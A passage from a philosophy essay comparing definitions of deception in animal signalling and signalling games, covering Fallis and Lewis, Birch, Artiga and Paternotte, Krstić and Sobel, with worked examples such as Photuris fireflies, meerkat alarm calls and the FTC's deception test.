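The states are equally likely in all of Fallis and Lewis's games. When they are not, ruling out a false state can worsen accuracy as measured by the Brier rule, a popular measure. The rule squares the difference between each state's probability and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for a false one) and adds up the results, so a lower score is better. Suppose the true state has a probability of 0.1 and two false states have 0.45 each. Ruling out one of the false states raises the true state to about 0.18 and the remaining false state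 to about 0.82. The Brier score worsens from about 1.22 to 1.34 because so much probability is now on a single false state.

By this measure, a sender who is doing her best with too few signals can mislead the receiver, and if she benefits, she might count as deceiving him. Fallis and Lewis always treat ruling out a false state as progress, and in an earlier paper they argued that the Brier rule is a poor measure for this reason. If they are right, a definition of deception can require a loss of accuracy instead of harm to the receiver. Anyone who prefers the Brier rule still needs another way to exclude the well-meaning sender.

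### The firefly at equilibrium

The reasoning that the well-meaning sender does not deceive also implies that the *Photuris* firefly does not deceive once males have adjusted to the mimicry, because they then learn from her flash only that the patch of forest is not empty. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted this result, although they agreed with Skyrms that the flash seems deceptive. The result is a considerable problem for their view because they had themselves given fireflies as an example of why a definition of deception should not require intentions.

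They considered two ways to avoid this conclusion. One was to allow a signal to mislead without reducing accuracy, but then the street performer's empty cup would mislead as well. The other was to say that a sender deceives by merely preventing the receiver from becoming better informed, as Hauser had, and as Fallis had in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*. On this view the firefly is a deceiver, but most philosophers would say that someone who does this is keeping another person in the dark, not deceiving them.

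Fallis and Lewis also cited Skyrms's remark that the flash can be taken to mean "I am the kind who sends this signal", which is true. Skyrms had added that this was only a half-truth. Godfrey-Smith replied that telling half the truth is not the same as telling a half-truth.

Whether a signal reduces accuracy can also depend on how finely one divides the states. A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* imagines a population in which 49 percent of people are good and truthful, 49 percent are evil and truthful, and 2 percent are evil liars. Suppose you ask a stranger, "Are you good?", and the stranger, who is an evil liar, says yes. If the only states are good and evil, the answer has clearly misled you, because the probability of "evil" has fallen from 51 percent to about 4 percent. If each of the three types is its own state, the answer has correctly ruled out "evil and truthful"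 and raised the probability of "evil liar" from 2 percent to about 4 percent, so the case resembles that of the empty cup.

The essay's firefly example changes in the same way. If the only states are "mate" and "no mate", a predator's flash lowers the probability of the true state from 2/3 to 1/3 even after the males have adjusted, so it misleads by any measure.

One could treat two states as separate only when the receiver's payoffs differ between them. This would give the intuitive answer about the stranger, if all you care about is whether the stranger is good. But it wouldn't help with the firefly, because being eaten is much worse for the male than finding nothing. Fallis and Lewis later explained the deception in terms of the flash's content. This brought back the question of what a signal means, which Skyrms had wanted to keep out of the definition.

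### Birch's objections

Searcy and Nowicki's definition counts the firefly's flash as deceptive, since the male's approach would be appropriate if the flash meant a receptive female, and there is no such female. Birch objects that the definition is far too broad. Running away from an alarm call would also be appropriate if the call meant that a 4x4 full of poachers was coming. The definition therefore counts the call as deceptive whenever it benefits the caller and no poachers are nearby, even if there really is a leopard. Birch thinks the definition should depend on the call's actual content, not on whether some possible content would make the response sensible.

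This is a fair criticism of the clauses as written, but Searcy and Nowicki also explain how to identify X. They infer that Y means X to the receiver if signalers usually produce Y in association with X and the receiver responds in a way that suits X. Monkeys do not usually give alarm calls in association with poachers in a 4x4, so by this test the calls do not mean that such poachers are present.

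Other cases remain unsettled. The firefly's flash is associated with receptive females, but even more closely with "receptive female or hungry predator". If predators are rare enough, males do better by flying toward the flash whichever of these it means. A predator's flash is false under the first meaning but true under the second. Birch is therefore right that the definition relies on content without giving clear conditions for determining it.

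Birch has a more practical objection to Fallis and Lewis. The leading measures of accuracy often disagree in realistic cases, and it is unclear how a biologist in the field could find out a receiver's probabilities and apply any such measure to them.

The difficulty is smaller when there are only two states. An alarm call lowers the probability of "no leopard" exactly when monkeys call more often with a leopard present than without one. A biologist can check this by counting calls, without choosing a measure or knowing how common leopards are. With three or more states, the biologist may also need to know how common each state is and decide which states matter to the receiver. Searcy and Nowicki's discussion of frogs shows how hard that decision can be. Males with deeper croaks are larger, and females may prefer deeper croaks, but biologists cannot be certain that females are choosing for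 size rather than, say, age.

Fallis and Lewis admit that their definition may be hard to apply and that Skyrms's is easier, but they compare relying on his for that reason to looking for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. Their comparison assumes that a correct definition exists. Birch sees biological deception as a technical term that researchers can define to suit their work, so he considers ease of use in the field a legitimate reason to prefer one definition to another.

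## The view that the purpose of the signal matters and payoffs do not

Fallis and Lewis require the sender to benefit because the benefit explains why she sends a misleading signal. Two other definitions include such an explanation directly and do not require the sender to gain or the receiver to lose. Artiga and Paternotte's definition depends on what the signal is for, and Birch's also depends on why the receiver responds to it as he does.

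### Deception as a function

For Artiga and Paternotte, a state M is deceptive when it meets two conditions:

- M has the function of causing a misinformative state, or of preventing someone from acquiring a particular piece of information.
- M does lead to a misinformative state.

M can be a signal, another behavior or a feature of the body. The misinformative state is in whoever responds to M. The second condition is included because "deceive", like "convince", implies success. If M meets only the first condition, it is an attempt at deception.

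Artiga and Paternotte take a thing's function to be the effect that explains why the thing exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but natural selection favored them only because they pump, so pumping is their function and the noise is a side effect. Artifacts and human speech can get their functions from intentions instead. A screwdriver is for driving screws because someone made it for that purpose, even if nobody ever uses it. When Bill Clinton said "I did not have sexual relations with that woman", the statement's function was to produce a false belief because he intended it to, and it deceived everyone who believed it.

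This view separates deception from error without mentioning anyone's payoff. Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near. The call misinforms the others, but monkeys have alarm calls because the calls have carried correct information about predators often enough. Their function is not to misinform, and this monkey does not intend to mislead. The flash of the *Photuris* firefly, by contrast, exists because it made males of other species respond as if to a female of their own.

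The definition works only if one describes the behavior narrowly enough. The capuchin that scares others away from a banana uses the same alarm call that warns of real predators. The purpose of capuchin alarm calls in general is to warn, so by that description the call near the banana would not be deceptive. To count it as deceptive, one has to consider the purpose of calling near contested food specifically.

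Artiga and Paternotte leave payoffs out for several reasons. Researchers often recognize deception without knowing whether it harms the victim. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it was clearly deceptive, though nobody knows whether Nikkie lost anything by holding back. A predator that overlooks a twig-like insect may also lose nothing if other prey is abundant. Requiring a systematic benefit would exclude deception that happens only once. Artiga and Paternotte also imagine altruistic and spiteful animal deception, which would harm the sender.

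They accept that deceivers usually gain and victims usually lose. They explain this with two further assumptions, that misinformed animals tend to act less well and that a trait usually acquires a function because its effects help the animal that has it. Biologists can therefore still use gains and losses to find likely cases of deception without making them part of its definition.

Their definition also covers deception without signals. Some passionflowers have structures that look like butterfly eggs, and *Heliconius* butterflies, whose larvae eat the plants, avoid them. A cichlid fish in Lake Malawi plays dead and attacks the small scavengers that approach. On a widely used definition, something is a signal only if the receiver's response to it has also evolved, and the scavengers did not evolve to approach cichlids playing dead. Krstić considers the functional analysis the best current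 theory of deception, largely because it covers such cases. He thinks an account of deception as manipulation could cover them too, but nobody has yet defined manipulation satisfactorily.

### Deception as strategic exploitation

Birch limits his definition to signals. A signal S, sent in a state of the world X, is deceptive if and only if it meets four conditions:

- (a) Sending S in X elicits some behavior B in the receiver.
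- (b) S elicits B not because B benefits receivers in X, but because B benefits the receiver in some other state, X′, and S raises the probability of X′.
- (c) The sender sends S in X as part of a strategy.
- (d) Selection has maintained this strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that result when receivers perform B in X.

The most important of these is (b). For example, a drongo gives a false alarm and steals a meerkat's food. Here X is "no predator", X′ is "predator", and B is running away. Meerkats run from alarm calls because running has saved meerkats from real predators. Running when there is no predator does not help explain why they run. The drongo's call works because it makes a predator seem more likely to the meerkat, and so triggers a response that evolved or was learned for a different situation.

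Birch calls this an explanatory asymmetry. It concerns the history of the response, not its effect on this occasion. The meerkat might benefit from running, for instance if it ends up in a better feeding place. The call would still be deceptive, because that benefit is not why meerkats run. The definition therefore allows deception that helps the receiver. Birch's own candidate for such deception is the purr call of the pied babbler, a southern African bird.

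Conditions (c) and (d) concern the sender. For Birch, a strategy is a pattern of behavior of the form "in this context, do that" which can pass between generations through genes or learning. Accidents and one-off signals are not part of any strategy, so (c) separates deception from error. Birch thinks that theorists who require the sender to benefit are trying to capture this strategic element, but that the requirement is too strong, because a strategy need not benefit the animal that follows it. Condition (d) excludes strategies that affect the receiver only as a by-product. It involves payoffs, but they may go to the sender, the receiver or a relative.

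As Birch acknowledges, (d) amounts to saying that eliciting B in X is part of the strategy's function. He avoids the word "function" because not everyone accepts the theory of functions behind it. His definition therefore differs from Artiga and Paternotte's mainly in (b), which has no counterpart in theirs.

Birch also has a different reason for dropping the payoff conditions. Artiga and Paternotte appeal to the intuition that a white lie is still a deception. Birch gives such intuitions little weight and asks instead which definition would help research. A definition with payoff conditions leads biologists to look for a sender that gains and a receiver that loses. If some animals benefit from being misled, biologists who use it are less likely to notice these cases, or will describe them in terms that hide the resemblance to ordinary deception.

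### The firefly and the information bottleneck

Birch wants a definition to include the *Photuris* firefly and to exclude a sender who is doing her best with too few signals. Doing both is hard without payoff conditions. Fallis and Lewis's first account excluded that sender, but it also excluded the firefly once males had adjusted to the mimicry.

Both new definitions count the firefly's flash as deceptive. For Artiga and Paternotte, the flash has the function of making a male represent a female of his own species, and it succeeds. For Birch, a male approaches because approaching real females has led to mating. Even after males have adjusted to the mimicry, a flash makes a mate more probable, so it meets condition (b). The flash also makes a predator more probable, but it still qualifies because Birch does not require the male's probabilities to become less accurate overall.

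The bottleneck game of Shea and colleagues, where M1 has to serve for both S1 and S2, is harder for Artiga and Paternotte's definition to handle. Their first paper deliberately leaves "misinformative state" undefined so that the definition can be combined with any theory of information, and Birch combines it with Skyrms's. Sending M1 in S2 then puts the receiver into an internal state that is misinformative in Skyrms's sense. M1 can also have the function of causing this state, since the state leads to the act that serves both players best. M1 therefore meets both of Artiga and Paternotte's conditions for deception, although the sender is only trying to help. Birch concludes that their definition counts signals as mutually beneficial deception far too easily.

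Artiga and Paternotte's own examples give the charge some support. In one of their imagined cases of altruistic deception, an animal uses an old alarm call for a new kind of predator, and they say in a note that this is a bottleneck.

Birch's own definition excludes the well-meaning sender because the asymmetry is missing. He would argue that the receiver responds to M1 with A1 because A1 is advantageous in both states in which the sender uses M1.

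This is correct if the comparison is with what the receiver would do without a signal, which is to choose A3. A3 gives him a payoff of 2 in S1 and 0 in S2, while A1 gives him 7 and 4. But in S2, A2 would give him 6. He prefers A1 to A2 only because of his payoff from A1 in S1, which looks very much like the asymmetry that is supposed to mark deception. Birch's definition has no payoff conditions of the usual kind, but it still needs a baseline, and he does not specify what B must be better than to benefit the receiver.

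In Game 1, whether an amphibious female who sends M1 deceives the male under Birch's definition depends on the baseline. M1 brings him to the beach, where he gets 8. Without a signal he would have gone to the water and got 10. Compared with the water, the beach benefits him only if she is terrestrial, and M1 raises the probability that she is, so she deceives him. Compared with dry land, he prefers the beach only because he also gets something there if she is amphibious. If he got nothing there in that case, dry land would be the better choice. The benefit in the true state is therefore part of the explanation for his choice, and she does not deceive him. With either baseline, Birch's definition gives the same result for System 1.1, where M1 only rules out the aquatic state, and System 1.2, where it makes his probabilities less accurate. For Fallis and Lewis, the difference between these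 systems is the difference between withholding information and deceiving.

### From misinformation to false representation

In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte accept that Skyrms's notion of misinformation gives the wrong results when combined with their definition. Fallis and Lewis had made a similar objection. Reading "misinformative state" as "false belief" would not help, because it would exclude insects. Artiga and Paternotte now say that a deceptive state has the function of causing a false representational state by being a partial copy of a model. They call any internal state representational if it is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. The model need not exist. Some caterpillars look like a snake but not like any particular species, and a liar can copy a sentence that an honest person would say but nobody has ever said.

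They also drop the clause about preventing someone from acquiring information, which they say they included only because some people consider it sufficient for deception. They use monarch and viceroy butterflies to illustrate the difference between hiding the truth and deceiving. A bird that sees one of them cannot tell which it is, so the monarch's wings make a false state, "viceroy", more probable, but their function is not to make the bird represent anything false. Whether camouflage is deceptive depends on the predator. A gecko that looks like bark deceives a predator if the predator represents a false state such as "no prey here", but not if the predator fails to notice the gecko and represents nothing about prey.

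Whether this answers Birch depends on how one determines what a state represents. On one theory that Artiga and Paternotte find acceptable, an internal state represents C if the receiver has a mechanism whose function is to produce that state when C is the case. The male firefly's mechanism evolved because it led him to females, so his state represents a female and is false when a *Photuris* flashes. In the bottleneck game, the receiver's mechanism evolved to respond in both S1 and S2, so the receiver's state represents "S1 or S2". That is true, so the sender does not deceive the receiver. This is close to Birch's asymmetry, because the encounters that explain the response also determine what the state represents.

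Other theories of content do not give this result. Artiga and Paternotte suggest that Shea and colleagues' theory could also complete their definition, but on that theory M1 is false in S2 of the bottleneck game. If the receiver's state has the same content as the signal, the well-meaning sender again seems to be a deceiver, and Artiga and Paternotte cannot exclude her by requiring harm to the receiver.

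The revision also limits which organisms can be deceived. Skyrms wanted a definition that covers even bacteria and does not depend on false content, but Artiga and Paternotte now say that a definition must depend on false content. If bacteria represent nothing, then no bacterium can deceive another. Artiga and Paternotte reply that bacteria may have some minimal form of cognition. If they don't, the reply continues, apparent deception among bacteria only resembles deception, because it shares typical features such as a gain for the sender and a loss for the receiver.

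### People who mislead without intending to

Clinton's statement had a deceptive function because he intended to mislead. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, argues that human behavior can also have this function when nobody intends it. Developing his earlier analysis of human deception, he distinguishes the function of a behavior from its result. If an aggressive display fails to drive off a predator, a western hognose snake plays dead by rolling onto its back with its mouth open and its tongue hanging out. The result is that the predator goes away. The function of playing dead is to mislead, because the snake gets this result by misleading the predator.

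Krstić specifies a signal's function relative to a context. An actor who plays dead on stage does not deceive the audience, and an alarm call can have one function when a leopard is near and another when a rival is. Specifying the context addresses the problem of how to describe the capuchin's call narrowly enough.

A deceiver may know a signal's result without knowing its function. In Renaissance Venice, some women used belladonna extract to dilate their pupils, because people thought large pupils beautiful. Modern research has found that pupils dilate most when people look at someone they find sexually stimulating. Krstić infers that large pupils made the women attractive by giving a false, subconscious impression of sexual interest. The women could not have intended this, because they did not know about it. In his view, they were in the same position as the *Photuris* female, who flashes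 because food then comes to her, not because she wants a male to mistake her for a mate.

The example depends on the claims that large pupils looked beautiful for this reason and that the custom existed because of it. The research on pupils supports the first claim more directly than the second. If Venetian women used belladonna simply because it was fashionable, it may have misled their admirers without having the function of misleading them.

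Krstić's main purpose is to explain self-deception. If deception requires an intention, self-deceivers must intend to make themselves believe something they already think is false, and must somehow hide the plan from themselves. Some philosophers avoid this paradox by saying that self-deceivers are only biased by their wishes. In Alfred Mele's example, Sid is in love with his classmate Roz. She refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, but he concludes that she is playing hard to get. Krstić objects that if Sid has merely misread the evidence, he is mistaken rather than self-deceived.

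Krstić uses an example from J. L. Austin to show that ruling out accidents is not enough. You decide to shoot your donkey, which grazes in the same field as your neighbor's. Shooting your neighbor's donkey is an accident if yours moves as you fire, but a mistake if you aim at your neighbor's because you think it is yours. Sid's wishes explain why he believes Roz loves him, so his belief is no accident. But if bias alone explains it, he has made a mistake, like the person who aims at the wrong donkey.

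On Krstić's analysis, a person deceives himself about something when a desire, emotion, interest or unconscious strategy leads him to behave in a certain way, the function of this behavior in its context is to mislead, and it does mislead him about that thing. For example, a man who is bad at his job may blame his boss for each failure. He may notice that this makes him feel better without realizing that it does so by misleading him. If the function of blaming his boss is to mislead, he is deceiving himself. The same is true of Sid if the function of his rationalizing is to mislead.

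In Krstić's account, as in Artiga and Paternotte's definition, the deceiver need not benefit. Krstić gives the example of parents who persuade themselves that their child's death from leukemia was their fault, which seems only to hurt them. He also holds that self-deception need not be adaptive in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), a book-length version of the account.

Krstić argues that selection may not have eliminated behavior that harms the person who engages in it, because elimination can take a long time and society may tolerate or compensate for harmful traits. This explains how harmful self-deception could persist, but not how the parents' behavior got the function of misleading. They do not intend to mislead themselves, so the function has to come from some process of selection, and it is unclear what that process would have favored.

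Krstić admits that it can be hard to tell what a behavior is for. A husband who ignores signs that his wife does not love him may be deceiving himself, or his looking away from something painful may be an involuntary response to stress. Krstić treats defining deception and identifying it as separate tasks. Observable gains help biologists identify deception in animals, but there may be no such gain to observe when someone blames himself for a death.

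### Does deception need a history?

If functions come from past selection, a new trait has no function. Suppose a sudden mutation makes part of a population start misusing a signal, and the mutants gain while the receivers lose. McWhirter's definition, which depends only on how the population behaves at a given time, counts this as deception. Artiga and Paternotte say it is more like a collective error, because the misuse did not spread as a result of its misleading effect. They add that calling it deception would be as strange as saying that a signal has a meaning the moment it first appears.

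Oddly, the functional account implies that the first *Photuris* to copy the *Photinus* flash did not deceive the males, however badly she misled them. It counts her descendants as deceiving males, even though by then the males allow for the risk. Birch's condition (d) has the same consequence, because selection cannot have maintained a strategy that has only just appeared. On Artiga and Paternotte's definition, however, a human liar can deceive at the first attempt, because an intention gives the lie its function immediately.

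An arms race between deceivers and victims raises the opposite worry, that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire a function. Victims evolve to detect them, deceivers evolve new ones, and no version spreads through the whole population. Artiga and Paternotte reply that a trait can be an adaptation without becoming universal. Some male scorpion flies imitate females so that other males give them insects, which they then offer to real females. Most males cannot rely on this trick, but it clearly exists because it works. Artiga and Paternotte also adopt Godfrey-Smith's view that a trait's function is what explains why selection has maintained it recently. Feathers, for example, first helped regulate body temperature and later acquired a function in flight. There is no exact rule for how recent the selection must be, but it need not have lasted long.

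The two replies are compatible, but only in a narrow range of cases. Selection must have favored the misleading effect long enough to give the trait a function, but not so long that arms races would prevent it.

### Does selection bring the benefit back?

A trait spreads only if it helps something reproduce. If a deceptive signal must have a history of selection, its effects must have benefited someone, usually the sender. The functional definition might therefore contain an implicit sender-benefit condition.

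Artiga and Paternotte answer that a benefit may explain how a deceptive trait evolved without being part of what makes it deceptive. Once a definition requires that selection favored the trait for misleading, also requiring a benefit is redundant. Selection can also favor a trait that harms its bearer if the trait helps relatives who carry the same genes. Artiga and Paternotte concede that the mimic benefits in all known examples of mimicry, which is awkward because they treat deception as a kind of mimicry and also want to allow altruistic deception. They reply that their definition of mimicry does not mention benefits, so there is no contradiction, even if altruistic cases are extremely rare.

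How much this view differs from one that requires the sender to benefit depends on how one measures fitness. Birch points out that if the sender's payoff is her own survival and reproduction, a sender-benefit condition excludes altruistic deception. If the payoff is inclusive fitness, which also counts her effects on relatives, an altruistic sender can meet the condition. On that measure, nearly every animal signal with the function of misleading will also have benefited its senders on average. But it is difficult to calculate inclusive fitness in signaling games without counting some benefits twice.

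Even then, the two approaches differ about individual cases. A hognose snake that plays dead in front of a harmless animal gains nothing, but it still deceives on the functional account, because the function of playing dead is to mislead. Skyrms's definition, read strictly, would not count this as deception, because it requires the sender to gain on that occasion. The difference is greater for people, because a speaker's intention to mislead gives a statement that function even if nobody has ever gained from such a statement.

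## The view that deception concerns beliefs, with harm as a separate consequence

The economist Joel Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines deception by the beliefs a message produces, without reference to payoffs, function or a history of selection. He uses a separate term, damage, for a message that leads the receiver to a worse decision. Whether deception harms the receiver can then be proved or disproved for a given kind of game rather than settled by definition.

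### Lying, deception and damage

For Sobel, whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning. A message that means "the state is in this set" is a lie if the true state is outside the set, even if nobody believes the message. In the 2019 manuscript of the article, he gives the example of letters of recommendation that overstate candidates' abilities. If employers expect this and discount the praise correctly, the letters are lies but deceive nobody. A large bet on a poor hand in poker can deceive without being a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning.

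To define deception, let S be the true state and let M and N be messages that the sender could send. M is deceptive in S if, for some N that would have given S a positive probability,

Pr(· | M) = p × Pr(· | N) + (1 − p) × F

Here the dot stands for any state, p is at least 0 and less than 1, and F is a probability distribution that gives the true state zero probability. The receiver's beliefs after M are thus a mixture of the beliefs he would have had after N and entirely false beliefs. Compared with N, M reduces the probability of the true state, and it reduces no false state's probability by a larger proportion.

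M is strongly deceptive if, for some N that produces different beliefs,

Pr(· | N) = p × Pr(· | M) + (1 − p) × T

where T is certainty of the true state. The beliefs after N then lie on a straight line between the beliefs after M and the truth. N would have made the true state more probable and reduced every false state in the same proportion. All strongly deceptive messages are deceptive, and with only two states the two notions coincide. With more states, strong deception is unusual, because the beliefs seldom line up so neatly.

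Damage depends on what the receiver does. Writing v for his payoff and R(M) for his act after M, as before, M is damaging in S if there is an available message N such that

v(S, R(M)) < v(S, R(N))

A message can be damaging in one state even though the receiver does better on average than he would if the sender's messages told him nothing. Sobel shows this with a standard economic model in which the sender always wants a somewhat higher act than the receiver does. In some states, she sends a message that leads to a higher act when another message would have led to one he preferred.

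### Why the comparison is with another message

Fallis and Lewis compare the receiver's beliefs after a signal with his beliefs before it. Sobel instead compares them with the beliefs that another available message would have produced, for two reasons. If the receiver would end up with the same inaccurate beliefs whatever the sender did, she is not responsible for them. And if the receiver interprets messages badly enough, every available message might leave him further from the truth than he started, so under the before-and-after comparison the sender could not avoid deceiving him. On Sobel's definition, a sender with a finite number of messages always has one that does not deceive.

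The choice of comparison matters most for partial truths. Suppose the street performer, who has turned over an empty cup, could have turned over the one with the ball instead. Fallis and Lewis would still say that the empty cup does not mislead, because it improves on the prior. Sobel would call it deceptive, because the performer could have shown you where the ball was. He accepts this consequence and says that partial disclosure deceives whenever full disclosure is possible. His definition also requires a list of the messages that the sender could have sent, which is easy to supply in a game but often hard elsewhere.

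Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, use a different comparison, the belief that the sender should have produced if she had followed her equilibrium strategy. In one of their examples, state 1 has probability 1/3, the receiver wants his act to match the state, and the sender always wants act 1. She sends m1 in state 1 and chooses between m1 and m0 with equal probability in state 0. After m1, state 1 has probability 1/2, just enough for the receiver to choose act 1.

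When the sender sends m1 in state 0, she strongly deceives and damages the receiver by Sobel's definitions, because m0 would have revealed the state. Eilat and Neeman do not count this as deception, because her strategy includes it and the receiver has allowed for it. Under their definition, no deception occurs at equilibrium. This is convenient for studying what senders can credibly communicate, but it excludes every case of stable mimicry.

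### Deception without damage, and damage without deception

Sobel's terms describe the mating game in more detail than a single definition could. The table shows what each signal would do in System 1.2 if an amphibious female (S2) sent it.

| Signal | Male's probabilities of S1, S2, S3 | His act and payoff | Deceptive? | Strongly deceptive? | Damaging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 7/9, 2/9, 0 | Beach, 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
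| M2 | 2/9, 7/9, 0 | Beach, 8 | No | No | Yes |
| M3 | 0, 0, 1 | Water, 10 | Yes | No | No |

M1 is strongly deceptive because M2 would have brought the male's beliefs directly closer to the truth. But M2 would have taken him to the same beach. M1 is damaging because M3 would have convinced him that the female was aquatic. He would have been completely wrong, but he would have gone to the water and got a payoff of 10. M2 is damaging for the same reason, although it is the most accurate signal she has.

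In System 1.1, the only alternative to M1 is the signal that aquatic females send. That signal would rule out the truth, so M1 is still damaging there but not deceptive. Sobel's notion of deception therefore distinguishes the two systems, as Fallis and Lewis's does, but his notion of damage cannot, because the payoffs are the same in both.

The well-meaning sender in the bottleneck game neither deceives nor damages the receiver. Sobel proves more generally that when sender and receiver have identical payoffs, no message the sender uses at an equilibrium is damaging. If another message would have been better for the receiver, it would also have been better for the sender, who would have sent it instead.

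The firefly is again the difficult case. Once males have adjusted to the mimicry, a male would be certain that the patch was empty if the *Photuris* female stayed dark. This belief gives "predator" no probability, so it is not the more accurate alternative that Sobel's definition requires, and her flash is not deceptive. The flash is still damaging, because a male who thought the patch empty would have flown on. But if the only states are "mate" and "no mate", darkness would have led him to a true belief, and the flash is strongly deceptive. Sobel's definition, like Fallis and Lewis's, therefore depends on how finely one divides the states.

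### When misleading a receiver must harm him

Suppose a meerkat hears a drongo's alarm call when no predator is near. The meerkat can keep eating, stop and look around, or run. The payoffs are as follows.

| | No predator | Predator |
|---|---|---|
| Keep eating | 10 | 0 |
| Look around | 8 | 6 |
| Run | 0 | 10 |

The meerkat does best to keep eating if the probability of "no predator" is above 3/4, to look around if it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and to run if it is below 1/3. Suppose the probability would have been 0.9 without the call. The call's effect depends on how far it lowers that probability.

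| Probability of "no predator" | Best response | Actual payoff, with no predator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (silence) | Keep eating | 10 |
| 0.8 | Keep eating | 10 |
| 0.5 | Look around | 8 |
| 0.2 | Run | 0 |

A small shift away from the truth leaves the meerkat's payoff unchanged, a larger one lowers it by 2, and a still larger one lowers it by 10. No such shift can raise its payoff.

This does not depend on the numbers. Suppose a receiver chooses act B when his beliefs are closer to the truth and act A when they are further from it. If A were better in the true state, he would choose B only if B were better in the false state. But then B would look even better to him as the false state seemed more likely, so he would not switch to A. Therefore, B must be at least as good as A in the true state. The same argument applies if the comparison is with the prior.

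If there are only two states and the receiver makes his best response given his beliefs, a signal that moves those beliefs away from the truth either lowers his payoff or leaves it unchanged. A harm clause is therefore largely redundant, since it would exclude only the signals that leave his payoff unchanged, such as a false alarm that a meerkat half believes and ignores.

With more states, the argument still holds if the false states keep their proportions to one another, as strong deception requires, because the receiver can then treat them as a single false state. In the lecture *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) stated the result in both directions. Given the true state, one belief is more strongly deceptive than another if and only if it is more damaging across all possible preferences. A belief is more damaging across a set of preferences if it never leads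 to a higher payoff in the true state for any preferences in the set, and leads to a lower one for at least some. If the supposedly worse belief is not more strongly deceptive, one can always construct a receiver who would do at least as well with it as with the other belief, and usually better.

Weaker notions of deception can rank more pairs of beliefs, but deception is then linked to damage only for narrower families of preferences. Sobel's lecture includes these pairs.

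| Notion of deception | What makes a belief more deceptive than another | Preferences for which it is more damaging | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The other belief lies on the line between it and the truth | All | Any |
| Monotone, when true quality is the lowest possible | It shifts probability toward higher quality | The buyer wants more of a better product | How much to buy |
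| Proportional (the "deceptive" of the 2020 article) | It makes the true state less likely relative to the false ones | Each state has one correct act, and all others pay nothing | Which product to buy |
| Binary-action | It makes an unacceptable offer seem more likely to be acceptable, or the reverse | The receiver gains a fixed amount from an acceptable offer and loses a fixed amount from an unacceptable one | Whether to buy |

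The mating game falls outside the third row because the beach is a good second-best choice in two states. For the same reason, an amphibious female's M3 could deceive the male and still improve his payoff.

Misleading two people who have the same beliefs may harm one and help the other. Suppose a used car has a minor fault. An honest but vague description would lead customers to assign probabilities of 0.1 to "sound", 0.3 to "minor fault" and 0.6 to "serious fault". The seller's glowing description changes these to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which is deceptive by Sobel's definition. Two customers will each buy the car if it is more likely than not to be acceptable to them. A commuter accepts only a sound car, so the glowing description leads to a bad purchase. A mechanic, who can also use a car with a minor fault, would have walked away after the vague description and now makes a good purchase. If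 deception also required harm relative to the vague description, the seller would deceive only the commuter, even though both customers form the same false belief for the same reason.

Sobel concludes that "Harming R is a consequence of deception rather than part of the definition", where R is the receiver. This is right for strong deception, except in harmless cases, but it is right for the weaker notions only if the receiver has preferences of the matching kind. Sobel also recommends choosing the notion of deception based on what one knows about the receiver's preferences, so payoffs still influence which beliefs count as deceptive, even though the definitions have no harm clause.

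### The Federal Trade Commission's test

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, does have something like a harm clause. Its policy statement on deception (FTC 1983) lists three elements. A business must have said, omitted or done something that is likely to mislead consumers. The Commission judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or practice must also be "material", meaning likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product. A later policy statement (FTC 2016) repeats the test.

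Sobel leaves materiality out of deception but says that damage covers all three elements. He thinks it is sensible for the Commission to include damage, because its rules exist to protect consumers.

In its 1983 statement, the Commission equates materiality with harm, saying that "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept." But it defines injury very broadly, counting consumers as injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception. The Commission takes their preferences as given and does not ask whether the product they wanted was objectively better. It presumes that any express claim is material. An outline from NYIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers in New York, explains that the Commission need not prove actual injury. But BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*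 reports that James Miller, the chairman who signed the statement, thought Congress should define deception to require evidence of consumer injury.

Whether deception that changes a consumer's choice also makes it worse depends on what the consumer would otherwise have known. A consumer who knew the whole truth would have made the best choice, so a different choice made under deception can't be better. But a vague description would have led the mechanic to a different and worse choice. The Commission can therefore safely equate materiality with injury only if "but for the deception" means that the consumer would have known everything relevant. Otherwise, materiality shows that the deception influenced a decision, but not that it harmed the consumer.

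The Commission and Sobel agree about obvious exaggeration but differ about omissions. The Commission generally does not pursue claims that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and Sobel would call such claims lies that do not deceive. According to a note in the 1983 statement, omitting information that would benefit consumers is not deceptive unless it leaves a misleading impression. For Sobel, an omission can be deceptive just because a more informative message was available.

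One case from Sobel's lecture meets both standards. The company Machinima paid people to include footage of Microsoft's Xbox in their YouTube reviews and asked them not to reveal the payments. The FTC argued that presenting paid endorsers as independent reviewers was misleading, although there was no evidence that the reviews were false. In Sobel's terms, viewers were deceived if they became too confident in the console's quality, and damaged if they bought the wrong one as a result.

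Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) point out in *Truth and Deception* that other areas of US law treat lies and harm separately. Regulators can penalize a company for a material misstatement without showing that investors relied on it, but damages at trial typically require proof that it caused a loss. Their model also suggests a practical reason to distinguish lying from deception. In the model, the sender wants the receiver to think highly of something and has to report on it in an imperfect language. Higher penalties for departing from the literal truth reduce exaggeration but make reports less informative, because senders stick more closely to words that fit the facts badly. Higher penalties for producing inaccurate beliefs make reports more informative but increase exaggeration, which the receiver can predict and discount.

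### Limits of the approach

Sobel's results assume that the receiver responds optimally to his beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong or naive. Suppose instead that a meerkat freezes when it is certain of a predator and runs when it only suspects one. A signal that made it less certain of a real predator could save its life by making it run, even though there are only two states. Selection and learning tend to remove such responses, but a definition that omits the harm clause because of Sobel's results depends on the same assumption.

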